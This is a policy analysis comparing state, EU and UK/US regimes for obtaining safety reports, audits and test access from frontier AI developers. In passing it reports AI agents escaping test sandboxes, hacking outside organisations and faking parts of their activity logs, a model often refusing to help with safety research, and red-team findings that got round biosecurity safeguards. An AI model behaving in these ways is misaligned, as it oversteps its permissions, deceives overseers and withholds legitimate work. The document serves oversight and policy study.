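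A company can also replace the three-month interval with its own schedule, without the office's approval. Six months might be reasonable for a developer that rarely changes its internal models, but it would be much harder to defend for one that retrains them every day, since the summary could describe a system that no longer existed. The attorney general could challenge a schedule in court, but the law has no test for what is reasonable.

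### Can California ask to see the assessment itself?

The main provision on the office's role is section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. It doesn't let the office demand the assessment behind a summary, interview the people who wrote it or reject a summary for lacking detail. If officials ask for more, the company can decline. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but a short, reassuring summary gives little reason to open one.

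The same section requires the office to review incident reports from developers, but not the summaries. It also lets the office or the attorney general send incident reports and employees' disclosures to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That permission doesn't cover the summaries, so an official who received an alarming one would have no express authority under this section to send it to someone better able to judge it.

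Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use. SB 53 also exempts the summaries, incident reports and employees' disclosures from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. Confidentiality protects these companies' secrets as it does banks', but bank examiners, unlike the office, can check what they are told.

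Critics with different politics have noticed this weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation, which generally favours light regulation, worries that the summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. It thinks they will be useful only if the office analyses and shares them in ways that help regulators understand risk better.

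Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. They may therefore worry more about publicity than about the fine.

According to the California Legislature's records, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, and would have required those auditors to send the attorney general a summary of their findings. Legislators removed these requirements before the bill passed.

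### Which incidents must companies report?

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of the office. The developer fills in the office's form with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

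These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

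Under this definition, only the fourth kind of incident doesn't require actual harm. For example, a developer would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model until the theft hurt someone.

California's threshold for reporting incidents is high. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

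The second reason is debatable. SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs during a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was reportable deception, but would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company is the first to judge whether the deception is reportable, and if it decides not to report, officials may never learn that the question arose.

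From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report doesn't have to cover the summaries about internal use. The first report may be very short because, according to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover several later disclosures, including cases where AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

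The public does not know how many summaries California has received, which companies sent them or how detailed they are. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### New York's office inside a bank supervisor

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring New York's law close to SB 53, including the summaries about internal use. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's 15 days, and its maximum penalty is higher,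 at $3 million for repeat violations.

New York's bigger difference from California is its choice of agency. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird calls this a significant expansion of the department's authority. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees towards its costs. The office can also write rules, which could make it more useful than its Californian counterpart. If that power extends far enough, the office could require each summary to include, for example, a list of unfinished tests and any dissent among the reviewers.

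The department's examiners already read bank minutes and question risk officers, but they probably can't do the same at AI companies, because an agency's powers over one industry don't all automatically extend to another. Their power to examine banks comes mainly from the state's Banking Law and depends on the type of institution. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, and it mainly requires companies to publish or submit documents.

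The office might try to give itself the power to examine developers through its rules, and the department has done something similar before. In 2015 it issued rules that required many virtual currency businesses to get a licence and allowed the department to examine them at least once every two years. But it was relying on its authority over financial products, and a general-purpose AI model usually isn't one. A developer that objected to being examined would have a good argument that the legislature had asked only for reports.

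Even without this power, the office may benefit from its location, because staff who have spent years comparing banks' reports with the underlying records should be better than most officials at noticing what a summary leaves out. They could ask good follow-up questions, although a company might refuse to answer.

### Illinois's auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor do not start until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

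The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

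The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have been given the authority to carry them out. Bank examiners similarly assess whether a chief risk officer has the authority to do the job.

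The Illinois audit could partly make up for the weakness of the summaries. Illinois requires summaries too, and the auditor has to check compliance with the section of the act that requires them. An auditor could therefore ask for the full assessment, compare it with the summary the company sent to the state, and report anything important that the summary left out. California's law doesn't assign anyone to do this.

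But the auditor checks compliance with a framework the company wrote for itself. If the framework requires only weak tests, a company that runs them properly should pass. The audit is also annual, so the auditor might examine an assessment many months after the engineers started using the model.

Officials may also see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either office asks for access to the report, the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but it doesn't explain how.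 The company must describe and justify its redactions, so officials could at least find out what kind of material was missing.

Like California, Illinois lets a company choose a reasonable schedule for its summaries, but its text adds the words "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear whether the agency has to agree to the whole schedule or only to the written updates. If it has to agree to the whole schedule, it could refuse one that left long gaps between summaries.

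The states' main reporting provisions compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Summaries about internal use | Every three months or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Quarterly | As in California, with some role for the agency's agreement |
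| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Express power to examine developers routinely | No | Apparently not | No |

The disclosure statements in the table contain limited information. In Illinois, they identify the company, its offices, its major owners and three people for officials to contact, but not the models the company uses internally.

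### Could the states share what they receive?

Small groups of officials in California, New York and Illinois will soon receive similar documents from the same companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely with other states.

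Sharing companies' summaries would let states pool their scarce technical staff and give officials something to compare each summary against. If a company told New York that it had two concerns about a model but told California that it had none, officials who saw both summaries could ask why they differed. A company that expected states to compare summaries would probably send them all the same text, which would have to satisfy the most demanding state.

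New York might find it easier to send reports to other states than to receive reports from them. California's provision on sharing reports with other bodies doesn't mention summaries about internal use, and the "state agencies" it names are probably California's own. The Illinois act's similar provision covers only incident reports. Both states might need new legislation, or at least a broad reading of existing law, before they could send New York a summary about internal use.

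### Is transparency enough?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the states' approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing tests and safeguards into a statute, but a weaker one against supervisory access, since an examiner can read a company's latest risk assessment even if the legislature didn't predict what would be in it.

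Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, also considers SB 53 a critical first step. It warns that policymakers may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, but leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. On this view, the law should produce evidence now to improve later laws. Companies would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies would verify their claims.

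SB 53's reporting provisions support the first half of that plan much more than the second. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined the organisations concerned, including one at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

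California is already considering changes. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. In September 2026, he ordered new safety plans that revived parts of that bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

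The resulting recommendations, which are proposals and not law, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, and independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Newsom has already signed two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors.

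These proposals would give California more power than most bank supervisors' informal tools provide, but they rely on independent organisations for routine checks. Officials deciding whether to shut down a model would want to read those organisations' full findings, and probably the company's own assessment too. If California follows Illinois and lets companies redact what officials see, the state could have the authority to stop a model without the information it needs to decide whether to do so.

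### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but doesn't itself override any of them. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says that would take further action by federal agencies or a court case, and advises companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remain fully operative. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) said in August that the future of some state laws was unclear.

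The three laws may be turning into a national standard without an act of Congress. Developers don't usually build separate models for each state, so they have good reason to follow the strictest rule everywhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism". Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills.

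California and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal requirements that are at least as strict as the state's incident rules, and a company that meets them no longer has to report incidents to the state separately. This option covers only the incident provisions, so the company would still have to send California its summaries about internal use.

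Illinois would let a company comply with a designated federal standard instead of the whole act, including the summaries, but only if that standard required independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own. If Congress passed a law that required incident reports but no audits, companies could use it to satisfy California's incident rules, but they would still need an independent audit under Illinois law unless Congress also overrode the states.

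## What can the European Commission demand under the AI Act?

The European Commission can ask a company for its risk assessments and fine it for refusing, whereas the officials who receive California's summaries have no power to ask for the assessments behind them. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It exercises them through its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

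### Which developers have to notify the Commission?

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative.

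According to the act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), developers plan their computing well in advance, so they should know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before its release. This partly answers Kwon and Casper's objection that a power to request documents is of little use to officials who don't know which systems exist. But the Commission wouldn't learn from a notification what the company's engineers were using the model for.

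Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers

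The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks in question, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, Article 55 doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

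### Requests, tests, corrective measures and fines

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's three main powers, which escalate from requesting information to evaluating the model to imposing corrective measures.

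Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the act requires a developer to write, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", in the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service. The AI Office may first talk to the company in a "structured dialogue". The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A company that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

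The Commission can send a request under Article 91 without suspecting a breach or opening formal proceedings. In this respect, the power is more like supervision than criminal investigation. But each request is for something specific, and once the company has answered, it doesn't have to provide anything more until the next request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office can test a model only if the company's answers under Article 91 were insufficient or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

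*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for such a test, up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the developer can't watch the tests and quietly train its model to pass them.

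The Commission can hire independent experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator already embedded in a company would know its systems best but might have trouble qualifying.

This is deeper access to a model than the three American states have given their officials, but it covers only the model. An engineer with full access to the weights ordinarily can't open the directors' papers, and an official with the same permissions couldn't either.

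If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

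If a company ignores an information request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if it has done nothing else wrong. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.

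Before these powers began, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. That spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would make sure it got access, if needed, once enforcement started in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). It is less certain whether the Commission will impose large fines. In July, after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

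### What do signatories of the code of practice send?

Article 55 is short, and the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter agree to send the AI Office several documents without waiting for a request:

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company adopting or updating it | When the company tests its models, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible |
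| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith | Test results, safeguards, the argument that the risks are acceptable, and how the company decided to proceed |
| Updated model report | After changes that undermine the earlier argument, and usually every six months for the company's most capable models | What has changed and a new assessment of the risks |
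| Serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | What happened, the model's part in it, and what the company is doing about it |

The office ordinarily gets the framework and model reports without redactions, whereas Illinois lets developers redact the audit reports they send to officials. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Breaches are reportable even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face hack, which fell below California's threshold, looks much more like a reportable incident under the code.

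Signatories also have to divide up responsibility for risk. The code suggests giving oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, and directors are expected to make sure that those responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The framework has to describe this division, so the AI Office learns who is supposed to tell the directors about a risk. But the code doesn't require a company to send the AI Office what the directors were actually told.

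The model report comes closer to this, because in it the company has to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. A candid company might mention that two reviewers objected. But the company writes the report for a regulator, usually after the decision, so it would find it easier to describe how well the process worked than to dwell on the objections.

The AI Office receives less information about models used internally. Kwon and Casper point out that the model report is due only when a company places a model on the market. If a model never leaves the company, the office would mainly see the framework, which is a high-level description of procedures, and any serious incident reports. A company must update a report only if it judges that something material has changed, so a long series of small changes may never trigger an update.

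By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is the notable non-signatory among leading Western developers, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

Meta still has to obey Article 55, and the Commission has the same powers over it as over the code's signatories. A company that doesn't follow the code must show that it has other adequate means of complying. The Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The AI Office would have to ask Meta for material that signatories send automatically, and would need to know when to ask.

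### Could the AI Office ask for board minutes?

Article 91 doesn't mention board minutes or internal audit reports. Whether it covers them depends on the phrase "any additional information", which the EU's courts have not yet had time to interpret.

Article 91 arguably covers internal documents such as risk assessments and board papers. It lets the Commission request "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance, and it excludes no category of document. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks, so evidence of how their staff did this is relevant to compliance. Article 92 also mentions talks with a developer about its "internal procedures", which suggests that legislators expected officials to look beyond the model.

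The AI Office has another reason to seek internal documents from a signatory that relies on the code to show that it complies with the act. Suppose the company's framework assigns oversight to a board committee and checking to its internal auditors. The AI Office then needs to know whether the committee met and what the auditors found, and the minutes and the audit report are the most direct evidence of both.

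A company's lawyers could argue that Article 91 separates "documentation", meaning the papers the act requires a developer to write, from "information", which a company could give by answering a question. On this reading, the AI Office could ask whether the committee discussed a model's unfinished tests, and the company could answer "yes" without sending the minutes. A judge may not accept this distinction, though, because companies in EU competition cases have to hand over internal documents under a similarly worded power. The distinction would also leave the office unable to check the company's answer.

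A better reply is that EU legislators write wider powers into law when they want the Commission to have them. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, lets Commission officials enter the premises of the largest platforms and examine their books and records. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no equivalent. Article 55 also doesn't require a company to have a safety committee or internal auditors. Only the code includes those measures, so the minutes are less closely connected to the law for Meta, which hasn't signed the code, than for a signatory.

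Even if Article 91 covers minutes in principle, a request for them has to be proportionate, meaning it can't go further than its purpose requires. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a very extensive request for information because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. A demand for a year of board papers "to assess compliance" would risk being annulled for the same reason. The office would do better to name the specific model, safeguard and meeting it is asking about.

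Legal privilege is a separate obstacle, which the implementing regulation doesn't mention. If the courts applied the rules from competition law, privilege would cover advice from independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, but not advice from in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), or from an American law firm without EEA-qualified lawyers. Most of the legal advice in a Californian company's board papers might then be unprotected.

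Companies could fight requests they would otherwise accept, because they might lose privilege in American lawsuits if they give their lawyers' advice to the Commission. US banks have statutory protection against this, but AI developers don't.

On balance, particular requests would probably fare as follows:

| What the AI Office asks for | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Test results for a model on the EU market | The company must supply them |
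| An internal audit report on whether staff followed the safety framework | Strong case, because the report directly concerns compliance |
| Papers and minutes of the meeting at which a committee approved a model's safeguards | Good case, though the company could probably remove unrelated business |
| All board papers since January | Weak case, because most would have nothing to do with the act |
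| Every future board pack, as a matter of routine | Very weak case, because a request must specify the information and its purpose |
| An interview with the head of safety | No express power |

The Commission could therefore obtain individual board documents from a company, but it could not monitor board papers from month to month, as the European Central Bank can at the banks it supervises.

### Does the act cover models that only the developer uses?

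Developers can argue that a model in internal use falls outside the act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. If a company's engineers use an unreleased model to design its successor, the company could describe that as research on a product it hasn't sold.

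Kwon and Casper think neither exclusion should cover a system that does real work for its developer. The act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so such a system is already in service. They read Article 2(6) as intended for things like models built purely for safety experiments, not for speeding up the development of a commercial product, even if scientists do the work.

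But this argument concerns AI systems, and the act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the system built around it. For models, the provision on scope mentions only placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, however, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use normally involves connecting a model to tools and company data, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models would be covered.

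Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. It then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to favour the Commission. But the next sentence favours developers, because it excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Recitals help judges interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles don't contain, and the article on scope refers only to placing models on the market.

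Under the AI Act, putting a system into service counts only if it happens in the EU. A company could therefore let its engineers in San Francisco use a model and block its staff in Dublin, and it would lose little by doing so.

The dispute matters less for a model that the company eventually sells in Europe. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so after the release the AI Office could ask how the company had controlled the model beforehand. But if the model might sabotage the training of its successor, an answer six months later could come too late to prevent the damage. If the company never releases the model, the AI Office may never ask how it was controlled.

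### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of these provisions involves AI agents that escaped from their developers' test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

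Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

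These questions are about the controls around a model, and a company could answer many of them without sending any board papers. To find out why the controls failed, the office would eventually need to ask who had approved the tests and what warnings they had received.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings are a step towards a fine, but they wouldn't give the Commission new rights to see documents, because it can already request information and test models.

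The companies' best defence may be the research exclusion, since both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews thought the exclusion put the tests outside the act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. First, Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model's release, so it wouldn't apply if the model was already on the market when the company tested it. Second, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, so an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. A court may have to decide, and its ruling would affect every later request about an unreleased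 model.

### Seeing the choices behind the results

Even if the Commission wins that argument and gets every test result it asks for, it would still miss a crucial kind of evidence, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Developers decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions are partly value judgments, but a report can present them as technical steps, and nobody requires companies to identify them as decisions.

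Her first example comes from OpenAI's published account of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused during a test of its abilities, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or was refusing because of its training. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities rather than underestimate them. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an equally capable model.

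In her second, more troubling example, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests wouldn't show whether this was acceptable, because people who agreed on all the results could still disagree about how much monitoring to give up.

Martino Lena's third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, the company committed to embedded evaluators. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but she thinks such decisions then depend on the company's good faith when they should depend on regulators.

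Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such choices arise. Companies would have to explain what they decided at each point, though the office wouldn't prescribe the decisions. Officials could then compare developers and question those that differed from the rest.

All three examples come from public documents, so the companies didn't hide these choices. The code already calls for companies to justify the risks they accept. Her list would mainly make those explanations comparable, which would be useful to an office with about 40 safety staff, but companies would still write them themselves. A decision memo from the time would be better evidence of whether anyone had argued for delaying Astra, and the office would have to use Article 91 to get it.

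### Hungary's proposal

In an informal discussion paper published in October 2026, Hungary suggested that the EU go well beyond requests, with a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join a developer's work while it was building and testing a model. They would assess the risks themselves and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous (Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*).

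Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently made similar proposals for bringing independent experts into development and testing. But Tanács thinks that companies' voluntary commitments aren't enough and that governments need to take over such initiatives.

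Officials inside a company would have the highest level of access, and they would avoid several of the problems with Article 91. They wouldn't need to know a document's name before asking for it, and they could see a model in use before its release. With the power to stop development, they would have more authority than an embedded evaluator such as METR.

The AI Act doesn't appear to provide a legal basis for stationing a team of experts in a company indefinitely. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint experts only to evaluate a model, and only the Commission can request the measures in Article 93. The EU would probably need a new law, which only the Commission can formally propose. Most of the companies also train their models in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter a building. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, but a developer might then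 keep its newest models off the European market and continue using them at home.

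## What do government AI institutes receive under voluntary agreements?

American and British officials already test unreleased models with the developers' consent, whereas the EU would need a new law to station its experts inside an American developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute are government AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Neither is a regulator, so each gets only what a developer agrees to provide. In some tests, developers have provided a great deal, including versions of a model without its safeguards.

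### From Bletchley Park to the current agreements

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their next models before release. The British government's published statement of the agreement set no deadline for access and no penalty for refusing it. By 2024 Politico was reporting that the UK institute couldn't get some models before their release. Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee had raised concerns about this.

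The American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The minister responsible for the UK institute told Parliament that it had tested over 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

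Britain has published some of its agreements, including the memoranda of understanding it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memoranda are not legally binding. They deal mostly with economic growth and public services, and promise cooperation with the institute only in general terms.

NIST's announcements are the main public source on the American agreements. According to the May 2026 announcement, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. It does not specify how many days the testers get, which documents a company sends with a model, or who decides what to publish.

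### What developers supplied in particular tests

The following table gives more detail about some individual tests. It draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's September 2025 descriptions of their work with the two institutes, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent (the safety report released with it), the UK institute's own research and press reports.

| Model | Institute | What the institute received | Result |
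|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK | Access only after the public release | Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Both | Prototype safeguards, versions of the model from unprotected to fully protected, and documents about how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses | Anthropic restructured its safeguards |
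| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK | A version with some guardrails removed, the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors for dangerous requests, and internal policy guidance | Testers found seven general methods of getting round the safeguards against biological misuse |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Early access to learn how the system worked, followed by tests of the released version | Testers found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed |
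| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK | A version from before the release | Testers confirmed no sabotage of safety research, but the model often refused to help with it |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK | No access before release | The institute's director publicly acknowledged the lack of access |

NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Refusals can hide a model's abilities, as they did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. A version without safeguards lets testers measure those abilities directly and test the safeguards separately.

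ChatGPT Agent can use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf, and OpenAI used a second AI system to monitor for requests related to biological weapons. The UK testers could read the monitor's reasoning. When an attack succeeded, they could see why the monitor had let it through, whereas an outside attacker would have seen only that it worked.

CAISI's test of the same product shows that a skilled tester can add to a company's own checks. CAISI found two flaws that together would have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers first thought their other protections made the flaws useless. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

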